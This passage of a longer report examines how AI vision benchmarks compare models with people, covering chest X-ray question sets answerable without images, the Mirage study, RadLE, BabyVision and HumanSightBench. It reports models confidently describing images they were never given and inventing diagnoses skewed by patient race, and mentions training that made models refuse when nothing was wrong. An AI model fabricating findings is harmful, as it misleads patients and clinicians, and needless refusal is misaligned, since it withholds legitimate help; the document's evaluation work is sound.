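Another of their experiments shows why the last three points matter for claims of superiority. People and a trained network had to judge whether an outline made of straight lines was closed or had a gap. People were right 88 percent of the time and the network 99.95 percent, a result that could easily have been reported as AI outperforming humans. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, while people shown white lines instead of black still scored 91 percent. A second network, which could only use patches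 of 33 by 33 pixels and so never processed a whole outline, got close to 90 percent on the original task. It relied on an unintended cue in the drawings, where a short line with a loose end usually meant that the outline was open.

Matching the test conditions doesn't always remove the gap between models and people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole, as people do when they see a shape in scattered fragments. Three models answered the same 60 questions as people, with the same wording and scoring. People averaged about 67 percent, and no model scored above 30 percent. Only seven people took part, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In the wider test, the best model scored 88 percent on one type of question, where people scored 71, but only 18 percent on another, where people scored 89.

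### Should there be one standard human condition?

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition for human baselines in VQA. People and models should get the same questions, answer options and scoring. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom in or see the image at full resolution. If they can't, the benchmark's makers should label the human score as limited by the display. The report should state the viewing time, whether the question or the image came first, the image's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people per question and how much they agreed.

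Testing people under the same condition in every benchmark would make human scores comparable and stop developers from picking whichever condition makes their model look best. Guided search is a sensible candidate because models normally receive the question together with the image. People also answered most consistently under guided search. They all agreed on 45 percent of the questions, compared with 22 percent after a glimpse.

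No single set of test conditions suits every claim. A system that warns drivers of hazards should probably be compared with people who have only a moment to look, and one that inspects satellite photographs with analysts who can zoom in and take an hour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for a different kind of AI test, calls for a description of the human test conditions but doesn't prescribe them. A standard human score may also be mistaken for the limit of human ability, as happened with the 5.1 percent error rate of a single ImageNet annotator.

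The case for a standard is stronger if it is a minimum that researchers can add to. Guided search as Kang and colleagues ran it does not yet match how models work, because people could no longer see the picture when they answered. Benchmark developers could report a guided search score for comparison with other benchmarks, and a second score from people who can zoom, take their time and keep the picture in view. On V*, the difference between the two scores would show how much of the 38-point gap came from the display and time pressure.

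## Chest X-rays: a benchmark that can be passed without the images

When the Caltech researchers withheld the pictures from their 20 models, scores fell close to the level of guessing. But a model can do well on one benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. In 2025 the benchmark's makers reported that an AI system had outperformed expert readers on it. A year later, another team took first place with a language model that can't process images.

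### Three residents and a medical model

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Nearly three quarters of the questions ask which findings are present or absent, and most of the rest ask for a likely diagnosis.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. It condensed each report into bullet points and turned these into questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Pal and colleagues left out the X-rays because a model that misread one could have invented findings. Software then removed near-duplicates and badly formatted questions, and radiologists reviewed samples. In an early sample, 10.8 percent of the questions had more than one valid answer. After several rounds of corrections, the researchers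 found two errors in 300 questions. They list no check of whether a question could be answered without the X-ray.

For the human baseline, three radiology residents answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. They scored 65.66, 69.70 and 77.27 percent. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, scored 83.84 percent. Pal and colleagues called this the first time that AI "consistently exceeds expert human evaluation" of chest X-rays. In the later conference version, they dropped the word "expert" from the abstract but kept it in the introduction.

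The residents were experienced but still in their third or fourth year of training, so a fair headline would have been that AI outperformed three trainees, not specialists.

MedGemma's lead over the best resident is also uncertain. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 198 questions, of which MedGemma got 166 right and the resident 153. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 6.6-point gap would run from about -1 to 14 points. But they answered the same questions, so the right comparison is McNemar's test, which requires knowing how many questions only one of them got right. The paper doesn't report this. MedGemma made 32 errors and the resident 45. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about seven, and chance would produce a gap this large about 13 percent of the time. The gap would be statistically significant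 only if they had shared at least 20 errors.

However, picking the best of three residents after seeing the scores favours the humans, as it did when IBM picked its best transcriber. MedGemma beat the residents' average by 13 points and each of the other two residents by at least 14. These margins are too large to be luck, so it was better than two of the three residents at answering ReXVQA questions. Whether it was also better at reading X-rays depends on how much the questions require the images.

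### First place without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this directly in the Stanford University study *Mirage* (2026). They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with the X-rays removed. The model then answered questions from the held-out test set, again without X-rays. It outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and, according to the study, beat human radiologists "by more than 10% on average".

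These radiologists appear to be ReXVQA's three residents. The study describes its human figure as the radiologists' average, which for the residents is 70.9 percent, more than six points below the best of them. The text gives no exact score for the text-only model but reports that it ranked first on the benchmark. If that ranking included MedGemma's published 83.24 percent on the full private test set, the text-only model must also have beaten the best resident, by about six points or more.

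The text-only model had an advantage over the residents because it had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The comparison is therefore useless as a contest, but it still shows that a model can outscore the residents on this benchmark without any ability to read X-rays. MedGemma may have used the images to get its score, but we can't tell from the score alone, because a system that has learned how the questions are written can get the same score as one that reads X-rays well.

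### How the text gives the answer away

Asadi and colleagues don't list the clues their model used. Studies of other benchmarks have found several kinds:

1. **The question contains the answer.** *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, describes questions in which a phrase such as "urinary system" already determines the right organ.
2. **One answer is much more common than the others.** Asked what disease is shown in the right lung, a model can reply "pneumonia" whatever the image contains. For a knee, it can reply "osteoarthritis".
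3. **The benchmark has habits of its own.** In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In another benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that ask about them.
4. **The question has leaked.** If a test item was in the training data, a model may simply remember the answer.

A model can score well without the images by combining several weak clues. If a question has four options, a blind guess is right 25 percent of the time. If the wording rules out one option, the chance rises to 33 percent. If another option is a disease so rare that it can be ignored, the chance rises to about 50 percent. If the more common of the remaining two is right in 70 percent of such questions, a model that always picks it scores 70 percent on them. A person checking each question by eye could easily miss all three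 clues.

Making the questions open-ended removes the clues in the answer options but leaves those in the question itself. On the open-ended questions in *RadImageNet-VQA*, one medical model still answered 9.4 percent correctly from the text alone.

The third and fourth kinds of clue need different remedies. Pal and colleagues kept 41,007 ReXVQA test questions private. This protects the test against leaks but does little against habits, because GPT-4o wrote the private questions by the same procedure as the public ones, and a model can learn the habits from the public set.

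Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to measure how much a model could learn from such habits. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers of four, and test it on the fifth, rotating the parts until every question has been tested. Then they subtract the model's score before this training. On VSI-Bench, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 percent. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, it barely changed, although GPT-4o can answer 52.3 percent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Models seem to use mostly general knowledge to answer MMMU questions without the images, whereas VSI-Bench has patterns that can be learned.

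An ordinary test without images can miss those patterns. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25 percent on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had removed questions that models could answer without the images. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

### Four frontier models without images

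In an image-removal test, researchers give a system the questions from a visual benchmark without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran this test on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used three medical benchmarks and three general ones, two of them about videos. The study's "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images.

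The ratio gives credit for lucky guesses, so images probably supplied more than a quarter of the models' ability. The version of VQA-RAD used here, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75 percent with images would have a mirage score of 67 percent if it guessed at random without them. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8 percent without images and 61.5 percent with them, a mirage score of 71 percent. Correcting for guessing lowers that to 57 percent, which is still high for a test of vision.

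The study also states that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Its own counts for the strongest model, Gemini-3-Pro, contradict this. The model answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32 percent, and 69 percent with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA, a medical exam benchmark, images added 40 points to a score of 38. These counts come from a later part of the study and may belong to a separate run, but they suggest that the claim is too strong.

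### Omitting the image silently or asking for a guess

The models in this test were instructed to answer "based on the provided medical image", with no warning that there was no image. Asadi and colleagues call this mirage mode, because models often describe an image that doesn't exist. In guess mode, the instructions also state that the image has been removed and that the model should give its best guess and its reason.

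The researchers compared only GPT-5.1 in both modes, and it did worse in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it did better in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. The researchers suggest that a model in mirage mode uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. Another possibility is that the extra sentence changed the task in other ways, since it included a request for a reason and may have made the model more cautious. Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess. Under either explanation, this method would have missed some of those questions for GPT-5.1.

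To measure how often models describe images they haven't been given, the researchers wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them without pictures. They used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a heart.

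This percentage, the mirage rate, is easily confused with the mirage score. The rate measures how often a model does not flag a missing image, which matters when a hospital's image upload fails. The score measures how well a benchmark's questions can be answered without the images. If a model flagged every missing image, its mirage rate would be zero, but the benchmark's questions would be just as easy to guess.

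### The B-Clean filter

For a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers delete every question that at least one model got right, then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after filtering.

| | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
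|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** (1,042 questions, 240 left) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| **MedXpertQA** (2,000 questions, 514 left) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| **MMMU-Pro** (1,730 questions, 428 left) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
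| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The collapse on MicroVQA looks like proof that the models could hardly see. But the filter can't distinguish a question that the text gives away from one that a model guessed by luck. With five options, a random guesser is right a fifth of the time, so three independent random guessers would strike out

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 percent

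of a perfect benchmark, in which no question contained any clue. On MicroVQA, that would be about 508 good questions.

The three models answered far more than a fifth of the questions correctly, so clues in the text, leaked items or both must have helped them. But their correct answers overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The filter left 240 of the 1,042 questions, and would have left about 219 if the models' correct answers had been independent of one another. If the models had relied on clues that any good model could use, they would have answered the same questions correctly much more often. On the other two benchmarks, their correct answers overlapped considerably more.

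The filter also lowers the scores of the models used to build it. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image in half of the questions and otherwise gives a fixed guess, which is right one time in five. It scores 60 percent with images. B-Clean deletes every question on which the fixed guess is right, and the model scores 50 percent on the rest. Its score drops ten points even though the benchmark contained no clues and its ability to read the images hasn't changed. A model that relies more on the text loses more, because the remaining questions are the ones where its text-based guesses are wrong. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could end up at 15.4 percent on MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

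A new model's score can't be compared with these, because the model wasn't used in the filtering and its own lucky guesses would remain. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe B-Clean as a relative comparison among the models tested. They also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, but they finished about five questions apart on one benchmark and ten on the other, differences that chance could easily produce.

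Researchers could reduce the role of luck by asking each question several times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and deleting only the questions that a model consistently gets right. As another safeguard, Brown and colleagues compare their filter with deleting the same number of questions at random. When their filter removed 54 percent of VSI-Bench, a trained model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random deletion left it at 12.4.

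### What the study does not claim

Asadi and colleagues write that they are not claiming that models never use images, or that all high benchmark scores are invalid. The B-Clean results are evidence that models do use images. On the MMMU-Pro questions that no model had answered correctly without images, all three scored at least 67 percent with them. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi said that AI models are "very good at interpreting images", but also very good at sounding convincing.

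Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as a sign that architects, film editors and others whose jobs depend on visual understanding are probably safe from AI until entirely new techniques arrive. The study can't support this prediction. It found that certain tests don't measure vision well, which leaves open how good the models' vision is.

Later studies have found very different mirage rates. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about missing medical images. The models invented a diagnosis in 18 percent of about 11,700 responses and declined in the rest. The invented diagnoses depended on the patient described. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease, for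 about 77 percent of young Black patients with a missing chest X-ray. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57 to 75 percent for 14 models on 19,004 samples, which included blank and unrelated images as well as relevant ones. The rate evidently depends heavily on the wording of the request and on what replaces the image.

Developers can also reduce this behavior through training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training cut mirage rates from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent across ten base models. The remaining failures mostly involved a mismatched image from the same field, such as another patient's scan. But the training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer when nothing was wrong with the image.

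### Swapping the X-ray instead of removing it

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that its answer alone can't show whether it did. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found another problem with removing images. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems with public parameters, and replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For three vision-language models that normally use the X-ray, every answer they gave about whether a finding was present was then "no". Their accuracy equalled the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. On a test with many such questions, they would have seemed not to need the X-rays.

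The researchers therefore swapped each X-ray for one from another patient who matched the first on the finding in question, and separately for one from a patient who differed on it. A correct answer should stay the same after the first swap and change after the second.

Four systems kept 74 to 82 percent of their correct answers after the first swap and changed 48 to 60 percent after the second, so they do use the X-ray, though far from reliably. One of the four, MedGemma 1.5, is a newer version of the model in the ReXVQA study. It kept 76 percent and changed 54 percent. Among the other systems, LLaVA-Med gave the answer "yes" to every question it answered, whichever X-ray it received. Mistral Small 4 changed about as many answers after one swap as after the other, so its changes had little to do with the finding.

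Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems with board-certified radiologists, all of whom co-authored the study. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems, including MedGemma 1.5, scored between 50 and 73. This doesn't overturn the ReXVQA result, since the questions were different, and it provides little evidence about the strongest current models, which weren't tested. But the comparison was with qualified specialists, and a system couldn't do well on this set by always giving the same answer.

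In a second set of 80 cases, the finding was always present. The three radiologists scored 59, 74 and 81 percent. LLaVA-Med scored 100 percent because it answers "yes" to every question.

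## Radiology exams and basic visual tasks: what one score says about general ability

Even a benchmark that can't be answered without the images may reveal little about how well a system sees in general. In November 2025, researchers in India reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken radiology trainees on a set of difficult scans. Two months later, another team found that the same model could answer only half of a set of visual puzzles, such as mazes and piles of blocks to count. Adults scored 94 percent on the puzzles, and six-year-olds beat the model on a short version.

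In psychology, construct validity is how well a test score supports a conclusion about the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers cannot directly observe this ability, called the "construct", so they infer it from answers to particular questions.

### Fifty difficult scans

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five chat models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. They showed one image per case, without the patient's history, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match with the reference diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

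Two experienced radiologists picked the 50 cases from those sent in by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. They chose complex cases of a kind that both had seen in the past five years, and the image alone had to be enough for a definite diagnosis. Datta and colleagues call the set deliberately biased towards hard cases, so the scores don't estimate accuracy on routine scans. The selection may also favour radiologists, because a case had little chance of being included if software could diagnose it from the image but no radiologist could.

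| | Score, percent | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, average of four | 83 | 75–90 |
| Trainees, average of four | 45 | 39–52 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 20–42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19–39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23 | 14–33 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 6–19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0–3 |

The specialists' lead over the models is far too large to be luck. The trainees' overall score of 45 percent is more doubtful, because the paper reports higher scores for them on every type of image: 57 percent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays. An overall score can't be lower than all three of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, the three scores average about 56 percent. The same calculation reproduces every model's overall score to within a point, but gives the specialists about 87 percent instead of the reported 83.

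In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same team gave the 50 cases to Google's new model. It scored 51 percent in one run through the web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs with a longer-reasoning setting. The title's claim compares 51 percent with the trainees' 45 percent, a gap of three cases. With 50 cases, the confidence interval for 51 percent runs from roughly 38 to 64. If the trainees averaged 56 percent rather than 45, the model was behind them in the first test and about level in the second.

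The improvement over earlier models is more certain. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least ten points higher than GPT-5 had on the same 50 cases three months earlier. The researchers keep the cases private and had switched off data sharing in the chat services, so leaked answers probably don't explain the gain.

Datta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 59 percent of the Case of the Day questions from the Radiological Society of North America, with no significant difference from expert radiologists. The later model o3 got only 23 percent on RadLE. Datta and colleagues attribute the difference to exam-style questions being easier for models than naming a disease unaided. The comparison with specialists was also imprecise. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, it used two senior radiologists and 95 questions from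 the society's 2024 meeting, which gives the 59 percent score a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

### When wrong answers cost points

The laboratory released a second version, RadLE 2.0, in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rates its confidence in a diagnosis from 0 to 4, or may answer "I don't know" instead. A correct answer given with high confidence earns the full ten points, an equally confident wrong answer loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

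Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers of any model and came close to the panel of radiologists. On the confidence-weighted score, the radiologists led with 988.7 points, compared with 758 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on another measure that rewards handing uncertain cases to a human.

In an invented example of how the rule can change the winner, Reader A gives a fully confident diagnosis in all 200 cases. Reader B does so in 120 and answers "I don't know" in the other 80.

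| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 110 | 100 |
| Wrong | 90 | 20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy over all 200 cases | 55 percent | 50 percent |
| Points if a wrong answer costs nothing | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs ten | 200 | 800 |

A is more accurate, but B scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than a seventh of the points a right answer gains. When confident mistakes lose as many points as right answers gain, B leads by 600 points.

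How large the penalty should be depends on what happens to the answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k*, a reader gains on average by answering only when the chance of being right is above

k / (1 + k)

If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good, as RadLE 2.0 assumes, giving a diagnosis is worthwhile only when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. If a wrong one does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 percent. A hospital that let software diagnose patients alone would want something like the 90 percent threshold. A radiologist looking for ideas about a puzzling scan might prefer a reader who comes up with more right answers, and could ignore the bad suggestions.

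The scoring of the levels between "certain" and "I don't know" needs careful design too. If a right answer at each level earns *s* points and a wrong one loses *s*, a reader whose chance of being right is *q* gains s(2q − 1) points on average. When *q* is above one half, this average is highest at the level with the largest *s*, so a reader who is 60 percent sure does best by claiming to be certain. To reward honest doubt, the penalty has to grow faster than the reward as stated confidence rises. For example, if a low-confidence answer earned six points or lost two, and a high-confidence one earned or lost ten, claiming high confidence would raise the expected score only for readers who are more than two-thirds sure. The Decoder doesn't give RadLE 2.0's points for the middle levels, so it is unclear whether the test has this flaw.

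The gap of about 231 points between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 may have little to do with visual ability. A model could almost close it by changing 23 fully confident wrong answers to "I don't know", without recognising any more diseases. The laboratory found that several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine tried nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

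Developers can train models to withhold uncertain answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a method for making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medical images. When the model withheld recommendations below a set confidence level, it made fewer wrong recommendations than the comparison models.

The two versions of RadLE can't be compared directly. Readers who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 83 percent right would have scored 1,320 points. The radiologists scored 988.7, so they found the new cases harder, were less than fully confident, or both. The laboratory has announced a full paper but had not published it when The Decoder reported the results, and The Decoder doesn't explain how the 200 cases were chosen. If the laboratory again picked hard cases with a clear answer, the near-tie in accuracy applies only to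 cases of that kind.

### Puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to test visual skills that people develop early and that need hardly any language or knowledge. They took the types of task from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar images. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each question. The final set has 388 questions of 22 types.

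Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the whole set and averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. The table shows scores for some of the types, in percent.

| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following curves through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
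| Finding the rule in a pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Choosing the right view of a 3D structure | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Counting blocks in a 3D pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Finding two identical figures | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Matching the ends of tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |

Tasks that seem to need the same skill can have very different scores. Gemini 3 Pro usually followed curves through crossings correctly but rarely matched the ends of tangled lines, a task GPT-5.2 did better on. The task types average fewer than 18 questions each, so small differences mean little. But Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 70 points between the two tasks is large enough to suggest that "visual tracking", as Chen and colleagues call both, isn't a single ability in this model.

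The most newsworthy result, the comparison with children, rests on much less evidence. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, and allowed them 45 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions. Most of the other models did worse than the average three-year-old. According to the abstract, even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", but they scored below Gemini 3 Pro, so they must have found many of the questions hard.

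Chen and colleagues suspect that the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had to trace three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. It described each line's route in words, but switched lines at a crossing and matched two items to the wrong bins. If putting the answer into words were the only difficulty, a model that could draw its solution should do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, and the best one solved 18.3 percent of them but none of the mazes. This counts somewhat against the explanation, though the image generators were different models from those that answered in words.

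By June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI at 68.5 percent. The gap between adults and the best model had shrunk from 44 points to 26 in about five months.

Some of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues published the benchmark's questions, and they had also collected 1,400 training examples in the same way to study how much training helps. Improvement through practice is real, but a model trained on these 22 types of puzzle may still fail on a type it hasn't seen.

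### Questions that people find easy

In November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues at ByteDance published *HumanSightBench*, a much larger test of everyday seeing. They collected 2,876 questions with short answers, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people independently got it right and it couldn't be answered from the text alone. Then they removed questions that models already answered reliably.

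OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, with 65.6 percent. It did well at telling similar things apart (83.4 percent) and at reading charts and other structured images (82.5 percent). It scored 27.5 percent on counting, and no other model did better.

These scores are generous to the models, because each had three attempts at a question and got credit if any of them was right. If every question had been equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, 65.6 percent would correspond to only 30 percent on a single attempt:

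1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 percent

If instead the model always got the same questions right, its single-attempt score would also be 65.6 percent. The true figure lies somewhere between.

The selection of questions, however, exaggerates the gap between models and people. Su and colleagues don't report how a fresh group of people scored, so the human level is 100 percent only because they threw out every question that any of the three people missed. A question that 80 percent of people can answer would pass that check about half the time (0.8³ = 51 percent), and new people would get some of those questions wrong. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models answered easily, which lowered the models' scores. These filters therefore account for part of the difference between 65.6 and 100, much as the choice of crops created the "recognition gap" between people and networks.

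Differences between categories within the benchmark are more informative, since all categories went through the same filters. The researchers based some question types on failures they had already noticed in models, which may exaggerate a few weaknesses. But BabyVision, which tested earlier models on different pictures, also found them poor at counting, so that weakness is probably real.

A single overall score doesn't show how well a model counts. Reading text and structured images make up 71 percent of HumanSightBench, so a model could improve greatly at counting with little effect on its total. Other rankings don't show it either. When Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, it announced that the model was second in Vision Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The same model got 22.9 percent of the counting questions on HumanSightBench right, even with three attempts. Kimi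 K2.6, which had done well on BabyVision, got 13 percent.

*GestaltBench*, the test of hidden and fragmented shapes on which seven people outscored every model, includes a control that the other two benchmarks lack, a set of 800 ordinary photographs of animals. Other images show animals from these photographs redrawn as grids of typed characters or as scattered black and white patches. The benchmark also includes words hidden in landscapes and phrases with parts of the letters missing. Eleven models averaged 78 percent on the plain photographs and 19 percent across the 12 kinds of altered or hidden image.

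The control rules out the possibility that the models scored low on the redrawn animals because they don't know what the animals look like. It doesn't show that people find the images easy. Participants missed about a third of the sampled images, even though the makers had already discarded images whose content people couldn't recognise. The makers also tried similar images as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. People solved 66 percent of the challenges, and three models averaged 21 percent.

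### From a score to an ability

Equal accuracy on RadLE would show that a model reads scans as well as a radiologist only if the model also matched radiologists on new cases chosen in the same way. The model would also have to get its answers from the images, which researchers can check by removing or swapping them. Finally, naming a disease from one picture would have to be a good measure of reading scans, a job that includes recognising healthy patients, comparing a scan with earlier ones and taking account of the patient's history. RadLE provides no evidence on this last point.

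Graders can check part of this by examining how a model reached its answer. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark built from difficult real cases, an expert reviews how the system read the images, and a correct choice based on a wrong reading counts as a failure. Lucky guesses and shortcuts therefore earn less credit. The check depends on the model's explanation accurately describing how it reached the answer.

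People take exams that leave out just as much, and the results are still useful. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, describes a simulation of the exam that certifies radiologists in the United Kingdom. Until 2025, one part of the real exam gave candidates 35 minutes to report 30 X-rays, about half of them normal. The simulation of the new format uses 25 cases, all abnormal. According to the report, the developer's model was the only one tested to reach the simulated pass standard. But 25 abnormal cases can't show how often a candidate sees disease in healthy patients. This matters less for human candidates, who have spent years reading normal scans under supervision, than for a model, which may have no such record.

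Exams also work for people because human abilities tend to go together. A radiologist who can identify a rare syndrome on an MRI scan can almost certainly count a pile of blocks, so the exam doesn't need to test counting. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested whether models resemble human candidates in a related respect. The study used 839 questions from the January 2026 exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialist training. It tried 12 combinations of model, settings and instructions, and the best got 94.8 percent right.

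The models' mistakes followed the human order of difficulty only loosely. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.40, whereas a simulation that treated the models as simply stronger candidates predicted 0.63. The models also did worse on questions that came with an image, even when they received it. Their odds of answering these questions correctly were about a third of their odds on the others. García-Hidalgo concludes that a model's score shouldn't count as the same evidence of competence as a person's, though the exams remain valid for the people who take them.

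There is thus a good case that one visual score predicts little about another. Gemini 3 Pro performed at or near the level of trainees on hard scans but worse than six-year-olds on puzzles. Chen and colleagues also report that it scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, the benchmark of university-level questions. The argument applies to low scores too. A model that fails to count blocks may still be able to find a tumour, and GPT-5's 30 percent on rare and difficult cases is weak evidence of how it would do on common ones.

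The usual reply is that these weaknesses don't last. The best model's score on RadLE rose from 30 percent to over 50 percent in three months, and on the benchmark's second version the best model nearly matched the specialists' accuracy. The January 2026 claim that the best models solve only half of BabyVision's puzzles was no longer true by the middle of that year. Any claim that AI is behind or ahead of people at a visual task should therefore include the model's name and the date of the test.

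This reply answers people who treat today's failures as permanent, but it doesn't show that a high score on one test carries over to the next. The gains have also been uneven. The best model got a fifth of BabyVision's block-counting questions right. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, still missed nearly three quarters of HumanSightBench's counting questions in all three attempts. The two results can't measure how much counting has improved, because the questions differ and the later ones had been filtered for difficulty. But they do give anyone who needs a model to count things in photographs a reason to test it on counting, whatever it scored on scans.

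## Prostate MRI and retinal screening: replication in new populations

A result can be correct for the patients tested but not hold for others. Researchers have checked for this problem unusually carefully in software that looks for prostate cancer in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. In 2024 an international group reported that its AI system had outperformed radiologists on scans from the Netherlands and Norway. Two years later the group published tests of a successor system on men from 20 other cities in 12 countries.

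Pathologists examine biopsy tissue and sort prostate cancers into five grade groups, of which group 1 is low-risk. The software is meant to find men with cancers in group 2 or higher, which doctors call clinically significant. Radiologists look for the same cancers by scoring suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on a scale called PI-RADS, and a man with a score of 3 or more normally has a biopsy.

### The claim of 2024

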